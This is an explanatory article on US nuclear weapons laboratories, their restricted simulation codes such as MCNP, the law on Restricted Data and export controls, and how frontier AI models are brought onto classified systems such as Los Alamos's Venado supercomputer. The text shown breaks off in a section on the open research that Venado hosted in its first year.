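# National laboratories, restricted simulation codes and access to frontier AI for science

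## Weapons laboratories, their simulation codes and how an AI model can be brought to them

The Department of Energy (DOE) owns the 17 national laboratories of the United States, and outside contractors run nearly all of them. Three of the laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons. Much of their work depends on large computer programs, called codes, that simulate how a weapon, an explosive or a fusion capsule behaves. The government withholds many of these codes, and much of their input data, from the public. Since 2024 the laboratories have also been bringing in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which private companies build and own. A laboratory that wants to use such a model on its codes therefore has to satisfy both the government's restrictions on the code and the company's restrictions on the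 model. Nearly all the public evidence on how this works comes from the United States.

### What the laboratories do

The three weapons laboratories answer to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous part of DOE that maintains the nuclear stockpile. *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes how they divide the work. Los Alamos, founded in New Mexico in 1943, and Livermore, founded in California in 1952, designed the nuclear part of every US warhead, which consists of a primary, in which explosives surround a plutonium core known as a pit, a secondary, and the case around both. Sandia, founded in 1949, designs the non-nuclear components that arm, fuze and fire the weapon, and fits the weapon to the missile or aircraft that carries it. Together the three laboratories have about 35,600 permanent employees. A Honeywell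 subsidiary runs Sandia, and consortia that include the University of California run Los Alamos and Livermore.

DOE's energy science laboratories, such as Argonne, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Berkeley, mostly do research that is published in journals. But the Congressional Research Service lists all three, along with several others, as doing some work for the weapons programme, and the weapons laboratories also publish on climate, biology and materials. Nick Generous, a Los Alamos scientist, said in Nextgov/FCW's *Los Alamos charts a new path on AI research with Venado launch* that people can study national security problems at an unclassified level too. A laboratory's name is therefore a poor guide to whether a given piece of work is secret, which depends on the project and often on which file a scientist has open.

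### Why simulation became central after 1992

The United States carried out 1,054 explosive nuclear tests during the Cold War. A designer who doubted whether a change to a weapon would work could ultimately test it underground in Nevada. The last test took place on 23 September 1992, and the United States has observed a moratorium since.

Warheads change as their materials age and engineers replace parts to extend their service lives, so each year the stockpile differs a little more from the weapons that were tested. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Advanced Simulation and Computing FY25 Implementation Plan* (2024) describes the three laboratories' joint programme for dealing with this. Shortly after the moratorium began, DOE set up a simulation initiative to let the laboratories certify the stockpile without returning to underground tests. Its successor now supports the annual assessment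 of every weapon type, the life extensions, and the investigation of any defects.

The laboratories still run experiments alongside the computing. By 2025 the Nevada site had carried out 34 subcritical experiments since the moratorium. These drive plutonium with high explosive but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. The National Ignition Facility at Livermore fires lasers at small fuel capsules to reach temperatures and pressures like those in a weapon. Each experiment covers only part of what happens in a detonation, and the codes combine those parts.

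The U.S. Code's *Stockpile stewardship program* section requires the energy secretary to preserve the country's ability to design and certify weapons and to ensure that the stockpile is safe. A related section requires the NNSA to set out a strategy for using each laboratory's scientific tools, including simulation, to keep the stockpile reliable without nuclear testing.

The moratorium is less certain to last than it was. President Trump ordered a resumption of testing in October 2025. In March 2026 a senior State Department official told senators that the administration had not decided what a testing programme would look like, according to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026). Two months later Energy Secretary Chris Wright testified that the laboratory directors had again certified the stockpile based on non-explosive tests, though he acknowledged that a president might want a test for other reasons.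 The Russian state agency TASS reported his testimony in *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*. New explosive tests would provide new data for checking the codes but would hardly reduce the need for them, since the laboratories also use the codes to design experiments and to stay ready for a test.

The demands on simulation are also growing because the NNSA plans to develop new weapon designs. In *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* (2026), its administrator told a House subcommittee that the agency will no longer define itself solely as a scientific steward and will concentrate on producing weapons. It intends to demonstrate novel systems within two years of starting on them. Old test data apply less closely to a new design than to a refurbished warhead, so more of the confidence in a new design has to come from calculation. Williams asked for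 $910 million for the simulation programme in the 2027 budget. The programme's main machine is El Capitan at Livermore, with a peak speed of 1.8 quintillion calculations per second.

### What a simulation code consists of

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory publicly describes several of its restricted codes, including HYDRA. HYDRA simulates targets for inertial confinement fusion (ICF), in which lasers or another driver compress a small fuel capsule until it fuses. It is a radiation-hydrodynamics code, which means it computes how very hot, dense matter moves and exchanges radiation. The laboratory's *Proprietary Software* lists HYDRA's components, including models of laser light, electron transport, magnetic fields, radiation transport and thermonuclear burn.

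Such a list rests on the conservation laws for mass, momentum and energy, which any physics student learns, but these laws are not enough to solve the problem. To calculate how a lump of matter accelerates, the code needs the pressure on every side of it. This comes from the material's equation of state, which gives the pressure at each density and temperature. To calculate how fast radiation carries heat through a material, the code also needs the material's opacity, a measure of how strongly it absorbs radiation. Tables of both come from experiments and separate calculations, and for some materials they are very hard to get right. One of Livermore's milestones for 2025 was to quantify the uncertainty in plutonium's equation of state, using shots at the National Ignition Facility and at Sandia's Z machine.

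A computer cannot follow every point in space, so the code's numerical method divides space into a mesh of cells and advances them in small steps of time. A Lagrangian mesh moves with the material, which keeps the boundaries between materials sharp, but it tangles when the flow starts to swirl. An Eulerian mesh stays fixed while material passes through it, so it can handle swirling but tends to blur the boundaries. Many of Livermore's codes combine the two. The mesh follows the material for a while, then the code shifts it back into a usable shape and recalculates what each cell holds.

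Validation means comparing a simulation's results with real events. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gives an example for ALE3D, a code for explosives and structures. Experimenters crushed a thin aluminium tube with a strong magnetic field and measured the deformation with strain gauges and laser velocimeters, and the simulation agreed quite well with the measurements. For a warhead, the equivalent comparison is with the underground tests of the Cold War. Livermore's plan for 2025 included adding more of those tests to the suites that the laboratories use to judge how well their codes predict.

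The list of physics in a simulation code is mostly not sensitive. The Exascale Computing Project, a DOE programme that readied software for the largest supercomputers, openly described a newer Livermore code, MARBL, as combining radiation, magnetic fields, fluid motion, thermonuclear burn, equations of state and opacities. The 2025 plan gives a better indication of what is sensitive. Its public version has some 80 pages on computers, compilers, storage and AI projects, but only one sentence for each of the appendices on the integrated codes, the physics models and validation, saying that the content is available on request from the programme office. Material available on request is not necessarily classified, but the withheld appendices are where weapon-specific knowledge would be concentrated.

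According to the plan, the weapons codes, which the laboratories call integrated design codes, contain the mathematical descriptions of the physical processes in a nuclear weapon. To simulate a particular warhead, designers add input data specific to it. Since 1992 the codes have also stored the lessons from old tests and later experiments. An AI model needs nearly all of this information to help a designer work out why a simulated primary disagrees with a test from decades ago, but it may be able to tidy up the mesh routines without seeing any of it.

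### Open, export-controlled and classified codes

The laboratories release a good deal of software to the public. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory offers MFEM, a library for the finite-element method (one way of solving equations on a mesh), as open source. The library also supports the laboratory's closed work. Livermore's project summary, *MFEM*, describes it as a technology meant to serve several mission codes. Sandia National Laboratories' *About Our Codes* lists Charon, an open-source program for modelling semiconductor devices, alongside codes that users must request by writing to a named employee.

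Export-controlled codes form a middle tier. They are not secret, but they may not go to foreign persons or countries without permission. The best-known example is MCNP, a radiation code that users must apply for. ALE3D, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory calls "limited access", has comparable restrictions. Livermore says that only US citizens working on mission-relevant problems at the laboratories, at the departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security, or for their contractors could use the code until Livermore made a separate version for industry. Users of the full version sign individual agreements. HYDRA is open to collaborators in fusion research, on specific DOE computers. Cheetah, which predicts how fast an explosive detonates using a database of about 1,000 ingredients and products, is available only to Livermore employees and partners in the Defense Department.

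These limits are based on a person's citizenship or employer, a particular machine, or a cut-down version of the program. A commercial AI model fits none of those categories well. Livermore's public description of its access terms does not address whether a licensed user may let a company's model read the source code.

The integrated design codes and their weapon-specific inputs make up the classified tier. The laboratories run these codes on classified networks, which the government has approved for secret information and keeps separate from the internet. Public documents describe the codes as a group, with little detail about any single one.

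### Restricted Data, or secrecy from birth

In the United States, nuclear weapons information is classified by default, while most other secrets begin as ordinary information that an official decides to classify. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*, Congress carried the Manhattan Project's strict controls into peacetime with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and named the protected information "Restricted Data". The 1954 Act, still in force, covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except for what the government has declassified.

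Because the law covers all such data, a fact can be secret before any official has seen it, which lawyers call "born secret". *AI “Born Secret”?*, a Princeton University analysis by Zhang and Henderson, stresses that this applies even to someone who works out the information alone from public sources. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a bomb on paper in this way, and the government classified his work.

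The main court test of the doctrine came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together from interviews and published material. The government conceded that much of the science was public but argued that bringing certain concepts together for the first time was dangerous. A federal judge, with some reluctance, temporarily blocked publication. The government dropped the case later that year after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court ever ruled on the doctrine.

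A language model does something close to what Morland did, since it assembles answers from large amounts of public text. Zhang and Henderson think there is a high chance that a court would hold a model's developer liable for an output that explains how to build a weapon, even if all the information in it was public. They also distinguish models whose weights (the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model) stay on the company's own servers from models whose weights are published. In the first case the company can filter the outputs, so perhaps only the outputs would count as Restricted Data. In the second, anybody can run the model without the filter, and if nuclear information can be retrieved from the weights, the file itself might be secret from the moment of training.

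Much depends on what the developer knew. The Act punishes those who communicate Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that somebody will use the data to injure it. A company might argue that it didn't know what its model would write. Zhang and Henderson reply that the judge in 1979 largely assumed "reason to believe" once he thought the information dangerous, and that AI companies have publicly warned about this risk. Their argument is fair, but it relies heavily on one preliminary ruling that binds no other court. No court appears to have applied the Act to an AI model, and Zhang and Henderson ask the government for clear thresholds, which suggests that the law is unclear.

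Inside a weapons laboratory, a scientist with the right clearance may lawfully receive Restricted Data, so an answer that contains some is not in itself an offence. But a model on an unclassified network could combine harmless facts into a weapon-relevant conclusion. The network would then hold a secret it is not approved to hold, perhaps without anyone noticing. The risk grows with agents, which are AI models that use tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. An agent that can run simulations can produce new results as well as rearrange old ones, and Zhang and Henderson single out AI systems of this kind as a case in which it is unclear when a synthesis becomes secret.

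### Four ways to bring in a commercial model

The laboratories have practical reasons to want help from AI models. Their simulation programme has produced many hundreds of millions of lines of source code, a core part of it in Fortran, which hardware vendors support less and less. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's plan describes work at Los Alamos on language models that translate Fortran into C++ and on a tool that searches the codes by meaning instead of by matching strings. A model has to read the code to do this work, but it does not have to design anything.

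Who else can see the code depends on how the model is given access to it. The table shows the usual arrangement for each of the four routes, though contracts can change the details, especially in the cloud.

| Route | Who sees the prompts | Who holds the weights | Who can update the model or switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the internet | The company's systems, and its staff as far as its terms allow | The company | The company, at any time |
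| In a government cloud | The agency, and possibly cleared staff of the cloud operator | The company or the cloud operator, inside the approved system | The company and the operator, subject to contract and security approval |
| As weights installed on a classified machine | The laboratory | The laboratory has the file; the company keeps the rights | The laboratory; the company can withhold new versions or end the licence |
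| As a model the laboratory trains itself | The laboratory | The laboratory | The laboratory |

Most scientists use these models **over the internet**. *Generated, Parallel, Scalable?* (2026), a study of AI-written code for supercomputers, used ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 through ordinary paid subscriptions, and notes that the researchers could neither run the two models locally nor inspect their weights. They ran all the generated code in an isolated environment, which protects the researcher's machine from the code but does not keep the prompt from the company that runs the model. *CelloAI* (2025), a paper on AI help for particle physics software, describes how coding assistants such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot send pieces of local code to a model that may be on a remote server. Someone who uses such a tool on a restricted program could send out a good part of it in an afternoon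 without attaching a file.

According to Nextgov/FCW, DOE's guidance in 2024 was to keep nonpublic information out of prompts to commercial AI. This protects secrets, but it also prevents the laboratories from using the best models on the codes that are hardest to maintain. A smaller scientific problem is that the company supplying a model controls its updates, so researchers may be unable to reproduce a result after the company replaces the version they used.

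**In a government cloud.** The company's model runs on data-centre services that a cloud operator keeps separate for the government and, for secret work, cuts off from the internet. The laboratories began preparing for this before any frontier model arrived. By mid-2024 Livermore was working with Amazon's cloud business on packaged versions of MARBL and ALE3D, had opened talks about a Google cloud system that runs without an internet connection, and had bought a cloud system for the three laboratories to keep on their own premises. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that in November 2024 Anthropic said its testing with the NNSA was, as far as it knew, the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

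A laboratory that uses a model through a cloud does not have to run the model itself and gets new versions fairly quickly. However, it depends on two companies, the cloud operator and the model's developer, and either may change its terms or lose the government's favour.

A company can give a laboratory the model's weights, which the laboratory loads onto a classified computer with no outside connection. Prompts and answers stay on that machine. In 2024 this was only a possibility. Jim Lujan, who managed supercomputing at Los Alamos, told Nextgov/FCW that the laboratory meant to split off part of its new Venado supercomputer for classified work at some point, and that OpenAI "may" have a role in classified computing. The first prominent case came later, when OpenAI's reasoning models were installed on Venado.

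The company has to trust the laboratory a great deal, because whoever holds the weights can run the model without the company. The laboratory gets a model that no outsider can switch off, but it does not receive improvements automatically. Each new version needs another transfer and, presumably, another security review.

A laboratory can take a similar route without negotiating by using an open-weight model, whose maker publishes the file. *CelloAI* lists full data privacy and offline use as particular advantages of these models, and argues that export-controlled knowledge can make a locally run model necessary. The laboratory then has to judge the file's origin for itself. The open-weight model in *Generated, Parallel, Scalable?*, for example, came from Alibaba, a Chinese company.

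**A laboratory can train its own model.** By mid-2024 Sandia had placed a contract with the chip maker Cerebras to train a model with 70 billion parameters, the learned numbers in its weights, on open data relevant to the weapons programme. Los Alamos was working on two chatbots for its weapons scientists, one to search a document repository and one to help train newcomers. Lighter methods include fine-tuning, which trains an existing model a little further on the laboratory's own material, and using a search system to place relevant documents in the prompt without changing the weights. Sandia was trying both, and regarded its search-based work on exploding bridge wires, a type of detonator component, as groundwork for using language models in classified settings.

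No outsider can withdraw a model that a laboratory has trained itself. The drawback is that laboratories train models only occasionally, while companies do so continuously and on a far larger scale. If Zhang and Henderson are right that a weights file can become secret when nuclear information can be retrieved from it, a model trained on weapons reports would also have to stay on classified systems, even if it were useful for other work.

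Whichever route a laboratory takes, it needs someone's permission. The decision may belong to the office that licenses a code, the officials who approve a network, the company that owns the model, or a part of the government that has never dealt with the laboratories before. So the useful questions about any such arrangement are who decides on access, by what rule, and what science the decision leaves undone or what secrets it puts at risk.

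## MCNP, a radiation code that users must apply for

MCNP (Monte Carlo N-Particle) is a Los Alamos program that simulates how neutrons, photons and other particles travel through matter. Engineers use it to design reactor shielding, to check that stored uranium or plutonium cannot start a chain reaction, and to plan radiation detectors. It is in the export-controlled tier of codes, and every user needs a personal licence. Most of the licensing rules are older than today's language models, so they show how a laboratory shared a restricted tool before anyone wanted to share it with an AI company.

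Los Alamos National Laboratory (2021) dates MCNP to 1977, when the laboratory combined several special-purpose programs from the 1950s and 1960s. The laboratory released a version for public distribution in 1983. Many users now work outside the weapons programme. *MCNP Site Support Newsletter Second Quarter 2025* (Little, Rising and colleagues, 2025) lists keynote speakers from the reactor company Kairos Power and from Commonwealth Fusion Systems at that year's user symposium.

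### How the Monte Carlo method works

Nobody can predict where a particular neutron will hit a nucleus, but physicists have measured how likely a collision is in each material. A Monte Carlo program uses random numbers to simulate many neutrons according to those likelihoods and counts the outcomes.

Suppose a beam of neutrons strikes a slab of shielding. The average distance a neutron travels between collisions is its mean free path, and this slab is two mean free paths thick. The chance of crossing it without a collision is e<sup>-2</sup>, or about 13.5%. Here a formula already gives the answer, which makes the slab a convenient check on the simulation. The program works as follows:

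1. It draws a random number between 0 and 1.
2. It takes the natural logarithm of that number and reverses the sign. The result is the distance to the neutron's first collision, in mean free paths.
3. If the distance is greater than 2, the neutron has crossed the slab, and the program adds one to its count.
4. It repeats this for 10,000 neutrons and divides the count by 10,000.

A draw of 0.5 gives a distance of 0.69, so the neutron collides inside the slab. A draw of 0.1 gives 2.30, so the neutron gets through. On average, about 1,353 of the 10,000 neutrons cross. The count varies from run to run with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.135 × 0.865), or about 34, which is 2.5% of 1,353. This relative error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of neutrons, so cutting it to 0.25% takes a million neutrons.

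In a real problem, the program keeps following the neutron after its first collision. It selects which kind of nucleus the neutron hit and whether the nucleus scattered it, absorbed it or split. After scattering, the neutron gets a new direction and energy, and the program draws a new distance. After fission, the program follows the new neutrons too. Each of these choices depends on a cross-section, the measured likelihood of a given reaction at a given energy. The user also specifies what to count, such as the dose behind a wall. These counts are called tallies.

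Thick shields are much harder to simulate. At 20 mean free paths, only about two neutrons in a billion cross without colliding, so a run of 10,000 would almost certainly count none, and reducing the error to 2.5% would take nearly 800 billion. MCNP uses variance reduction to deal with this. For example, it can split a neutron deep in the shield into several copies, each counting for less, so that more simulated neutrons reach the far side and the average stays right. *CardSharp* (2025), a paper on a Python library that writes MCNP input files, calls these techniques very powerful and MCNP the gold standard in radiation modelling.

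A student could write the slab program in a dozen lines, and the method has been in textbooks for decades. But a program that handles real geometries and has been tested against experiments is hard to reproduce. According to Little and colleagues, users now routinely define models with more than 100,000 geometric elements. Los Alamos checks each production version against a large set of tests, and for version 6.3.1 it added comparisons with measurements of how materials slow electrons.

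Good nuclear data take just as much work. The main American library, ENDF/B, reached version VIII.1 in August 2024 after seven years of evaluation, which drew partly on new Los Alamos measurements of plutonium-239. The government does not restrict these data. Little and colleagues announced that Los Alamos would put the library, already converted for MCNP, on a public website in July 2025. The MCNP package includes instructions for downloading the data rather than the data themselves, so the licence controls the program, in particular its source code.

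### What an applicant has to show

Outside Los Alamos, users get MCNP from the Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC), which Oak Ridge National Laboratory has run since 1962. RSICC (2025) reports sending out 5,027 software packages in fiscal 2024, including 1,530 to universities. Its quarterly figures for MCNP add up to 3,029 copies.

An applicant registers with the postal and email addresses of an employer or university and then writes an end-use statement. RSICC (2026) rejects statements that give only "research" or "education" as the purpose. The applicant must name the type of calculation and the application, such as shielding for a particular kind of reactor. RSICC also asks for the statement in the first person, because the regulators want to know what the applicant personally will do with the code. Applicants must declare any use for fuel-cycle facilities, ships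 or spacecraft, which federal rules control separately.

US persons and citizens of countries listed in Appendix A of the export regulation can get the code through the ordinary process. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *How To Get The MCNP Code* advises non-US citizens to request only the executable, which a computer can run but a person cannot readily read. US citizens may also request the source code, though RSICC asks them to justify the request. Anyone who is not a US person needs NNSA approval to receive the source code. RSICC counts every citizenship a person holds, so dual nationals cannot choose which one to apply under.

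Citizens of countries outside the list may get access case by case, often through a secure server that RSICC runs. FedScoop reported some years ago that citizens of Russia, India and China normally could not get MCNP but could use this server if they worked at American laboratories, universities or businesses. The server lets them run calculations without holding a copy of the program, but it is less convenient. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that cloud users wait in a queue and lack the interactive plotter, which people use to check their geometry for mistakes.

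RSICC charges for processing an application and keeping its archive, but not for the software. According to RSICC, the fee has been $940 since November 2025, or $1,182 for applicants who need a more extensive export review. The highest fee, $1,750, is for people approved only for the secure server, who have the least access.

Each MCNP licence covers one person, one stated use and one employer. RSICC's *Single-User Software License for MCNP® Software Code* allows copies only for backup or archiving. Someone who changes jobs has to prove that the old copy is gone, and RSICC still asks for photographs of the broken DVDs. RSICC also licenses each version separately, so a licence for MCNP5 doesn't cover MCNP6.1. At the University of Florida, UFIT Research Computing's *MCNP Policies and Procedures* requires every member of a research group to have an RSICC authorisation before the group can run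 the code on the shared supercomputer.

### Part 810 and deemed exports

The licence is based on Part 810 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which governs the transfer of nuclear technology and assistance to foreign nuclear programmes. Part 810 rests on the Atomic Energy Act, the same law that makes weapons information secret. Timothy Valentine, who directs RSICC, describes software in his presentation as an enabling technology that can aid proliferation. Part 810 generally authorises activities with Appendix A countries if the activities involve no sensitive nuclear technology. Sending a controlled code to any other country, or to one of its citizens, requires specific authorisation.

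RSICC's 2016 *Software Export Control Agreement* also bars distribution to citizens and companies of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. Licensees promise not to use the software for weapons of mass destruction, and not to use it for military or space purposes without government approval.

DOE can bring software under these rules after people have been using it for years. In February 2023 it asserted control over SCALE, Oak Ridge's suite for reactor and nuclear safety calculations. The control applies to all versions, including those that users already had.

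Los Alamos National Laboratory's training slides define an export as a transfer of equipment, material, software or information to a foreign national, by any means, inside or outside the United States. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". A professor in Ohio who opens the MCNP source code on a screen for a student from a country outside Appendix A may have exported it.

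This is why RSICC is strict about computer staff. An administrator who could open the files on a shared machine needs a licence for that exact version, even if they never run a simulation. RSICC warns licensees that letting any other person or organisation, including IT staff, access the software may be an export violation.

### Giving the code to a commercial AI model

The March 2018 MCNP licence form, the export agreement and RSICC's April 2026 guidance do not mention AI tools. The Los Alamos FAQ recommends text editors for writing MCNP inputs but has no entry on AI assistants. DOE's 2024 advice against putting nonpublic information in prompts probably does not bind the many licensees who work at universities and companies. Users therefore have to infer what they may do with AI tools from terms written to address other risks.

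The source code is the clearest case. Someone who pastes it into a chatbot, or opens its folder in an online coding assistant, copies it to the computers of a company that holds no licence. The licence does not allow this, and the company's staff may include citizens of countries outside Appendix A who can read stored prompts. The user would probably breach the licence and might well break export law too. If the company promised not to train on the prompts, the code would be less likely to appear in someone else's answers, but it would still have been transferred.

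RSICC's nearest written rule covers commercial cloud services. Since 2024, RSICC has told customers that they may run MCNP in a cloud if the machines are under US jurisdiction and meet a Defense Department security standard called Level 4. Under that standard, system administrators are US persons. The government versions of Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds qualify. Everyone with access still needs a licence, and the customer should send RSICC a list of users each November.

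An ordinary AI subscription gives a user no assurance on most of these points. A model hosted inside one of the approved clouds would come closer, but it is unclear whether that would be enough, because RSICC wrote the rule for customers who rent a computer to run the program, whereas an AI service reads the program's text and may keep a record of it. RSICC issued its cloud guidance because many customers had asked, and it could presumably settle the AI question with similar guidance.

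The manual carries much less risk, though it was once more tightly protected. In November 2001, an export control office ordered Los Alamos National Laboratory to take it off public websites. The current edition, Kulesza, Adams and colleagues (2026), *MCNP® Code Version 6.3.2 Theory & User Manual*, is in DOE's public online archive. RSICC still tells licensees in its general guidance not to post manuals online, but giving a model a document that anyone can download discloses nothing new.

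Users usually write their own input files, which describe the geometry, the materials and the source of radiation, and contain none of MCNP's source code. Whether the files are safe to share therefore depends on the object they describe. A textbook slab is harmless, but a detailed model of a fuel-processing plant could be controlled in its own right, and one of a warhead component would be classified.

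An AI agent that runs MCNP on the licensee's machine is harder to classify under the licence. It needs only the executable, and the AI company receives the inputs and results but not the program. One could treat the agent as a script, since scientists have long used scripts to run thousands of simulations unattended. But the licence allows use "only by the Licensee", and Purdue University's *RSICC License Request* tells users not to let others access the software under their credentials. That instruction is presumably about colleagues, but a cautious university lawyer might still want RSICC's view before approving an agent that has access to the whole folder.

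### How well language models write the inputs

Most researchers would like a model to write the input file, not to read the source code. An MCNP input is a long text file in a rigid format, and *CardSharp* describes writing one as time-consuming and prone to syntax errors. Interest in automating this work goes back at least to August 2024, when the programme of a user symposium at Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) included a talk by the firm Cerberus Nuclear on generating MCNP inputs with AI. Ndum and colleagues have built similar agents for FLUKA, another particle code, described in *Automating Monte Carlo simulations in nuclear engineering* (2025). At Oak Ridge, a team including Scott Greenwood and Christopher Greulich looked at turning laser scans of real facilities into geometry that MCNP can use. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models* (2025) describes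 the result as a preliminary coding framework.

Published success rates for AI models using MCNP or OpenMC, its best-known open-source counterpart, are hard to find. The most careful measurement is for PHITS, a Japanese code that does similar work. *PHITSBench* (Ji and Boriskina, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 282 tasks based on the code's official examples. A task counted as solved only if the model's input ran without errors and the simulated quantities closely matched a reference in shape, total and peak.

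Without any help, the model succeeded on 95% of the tasks that involved editing a working input and 70% of those that involved repairing a broken one, but it failed all 86 tasks that required writing a complete input from a plain-English description. With the manual and a specially written catalogue of the code's rules, it solved 57% of these 86 tasks in one attempt. Agents that could run the simulation and correct their mistakes solved 66–73%, but used more computing power.

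Most of the remaining failures came from choosing the wrong tally or configuring one incorrectly. This is worrying because a syntax error stops the program, but an input with the wrong energy bins can run without an error and produce a meaningless number that may end up in a shielding report. Someone who knows the physics still has to check the work. Real facilities are probably harder than the examples, since Ji and Boriskina corrected or removed tasks with overly complex geometries.

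In *Generating a simple silicon detector simulation with an open-weight large language model*, Bamber and Wong (2026) used a much smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, with Geant4, an open toolkit for particle physics. They gave the model reference material and tools, and 42% of 50 runs produced results statistically consistent with a reference simulation. With so few runs, the true rate could be from 29% to 56%. The rate is modest, but a model of this size can run on a researcher's own hardware, so researchers don't have to send anything off site.

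These figures do not apply directly to MCNP. Ji and Boriskina chose PHITS partly because little of its documentation is on the public web, so a model's training data contains few examples of it. MCNP's manual is public and OpenMC's inputs are ordinary Python, so an unaided model would probably score above 0% with either code.

The MCNP licence might make it harder to produce and share a similar catalogue for MCNP. Ji and Boriskina made theirs by having a language model search the PHITS source code for permitted values and undocumented behaviour, and an expert then corrected the result. An MCNP licensee who tried this with a commercial model would run into the source code problem described above. A local open-weight model would avoid sending the code to a company, but the licence also reserves the right to make and distribute derivative works, so sharing the finished catalogue might need permission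 from Los Alamos.

The developers of PHITS have prepared manuals, lecture materials and sample inputs for their users' AI assistants to search, and added their own warnings about common mistakes (Sato, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2026, *Toward AI-Agent-Driven Particle Transport Simulations*). Los Alamos could do the same for MCNP without releasing any source code.

### Whether open alternatives make the restriction pointless

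OpenMC began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2011. Anyone can download it with its source code, including physicists in countries outside Appendix A. It simulates neutrons and photons, calculates whether an assembly of nuclear material can sustain a chain reaction, and uses the same public data libraries as MCNP. One can argue that RSICC's reviews and fees therefore mostly burden honest users, since a government that wants a bomb would use other software.

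The usual reply is that DOE is controlling the validation and support that come with MCNP, not the method. MCNP users get a program that Los Alamos has tested for decades, a help desk, and classes open only to licence holders. Anyone who starts with another code has to show that it gives reliable answers for their problem, which in nuclear work can take longer than the calculation.

This point still has some merit, but less than it used to. Los Alamos now publishes the manual and the validation reports, and discusses the code at symposia open to users worldwide. OpenMC's users have also tested it for years. Only the program, its source code and the training still require a licence, and a capable foreign laboratory could replace those with time and effort.

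A better defence of the restriction is that Part 810 regulates American assistance to foreign nuclear activities, and a government can reasonably decline to help a weapons programme even when that programme could get help elsewhere. The licence also gives DOE a record of who uses the code, where and for what, which it does not have for OpenMC. These benefits are real but limited, and they seem a stronger reason to check who receives the source code than to make a shielding engineer wait for the executable.

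AI models could further weaken the case for MCNP. If an agent can write OpenMC inputs, compare the results with published experiments and fix its own errors, it could do much of the work that now makes MCNP's support valuable. American researchers may also prefer a code they can show to any model without consulting a lawyer. MCNP runs only on conventional processors and can't use the graphics chips that supply most of the computing power of recent supercomputers. Los Alamos has no plans to change this because it would take significant redevelopment. Coding models might make that redevelopment affordable, but only if they are allowed to read the source code.

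## OpenAI's reasoning models on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos

In 2025 OpenAI gave Los Alamos a copy of one of its AI models to run on Venado, a supercomputer on the laboratory's classified network. Outsiders apply to Los Alamos to use its MCNP program, but in this case the laboratory was the applicant, and OpenAI had to decide whether to let the model's weights leave its control.

### From the agreement to the classified network

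OpenAI and Los Alamos announced their agreement on 30 January 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) promised "o1 or another o-series model". The o-series are reasoning models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer. According to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*, OpenAI announced the deal at a Washington meeting attended by members of Congress and Trump administration representatives, and presented it as support for American leadership in AI. OpenAI and Los Alamos had already worked together to test the biological risks of OpenAI's models.

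OpenAI's announcement listed mostly civilian research, such as treating disease, protecting the power grid and fundamental physics, and then covered nuclear security. It did not mention a classified network, but Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado would move to one, where researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia would share it.

Venado opened in April 2024 with 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper superchips, which each combine a conventional processor with a graphics chip, and 920 superchips with conventional processors only. Joshua Keating, who visited the laboratory in January 2026 for Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, gives its speed as about 10 quintillion calculations per second. That is several times the speed of El Capitan at Livermore, although Venado ranked only 19th in the world in August 2025. The figure presumably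 refers to the low-precision arithmetic that is enough for AI models, while the rankings use the high-precision arithmetic that simulations need.

The public accounts disagree about when the machine changed networks. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025), dated 15 May, describes the move as under way. In it, Mark Chadwick, the laboratory's head of simulation and computation, says the move had always been planned and happened quickly because AI was advancing so fast. Vox dates the move to August and reports that scientists used the system for a wide range of research before then. Perhaps the machine moved in spring and was approved for weapons work only in summer, but neither source explains the difference.

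Vox also reports that in May 2025 OpenAI's representative arrived with armed guards, carrying the weights of its o3 model in locked metal briefcases.

On 28 August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado. NNSA (2025) published an almost identical text that refers only to "o-series reasoning models", which could include others. Both texts mention research on guardrails against biological threats and on the ageing of plutonium, whose radioactive decay slowly damages the metal in a warhead's pit. Thom Mason, the laboratory's director, called this the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security on a government computer of this kind. The claim is narrow, since Anthropic had already reported testing its own model with the NNSA in a top secret environment in 2024.

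### The open research that lost the machine

During Venado's first year, researchers used it for unclassified work on materials, disease and the power grid. One team used it to train models that predict how and when materials crack. The largest had three billion parameters, while most scientific AI models have fewer than a million. It could handle five materials, including steel, shale and a plastic-bonded explosive. Earlier fracture models needed retraining for each new material. Los Alamos National Laboratory lists geothermal energy and weapons among the applications.

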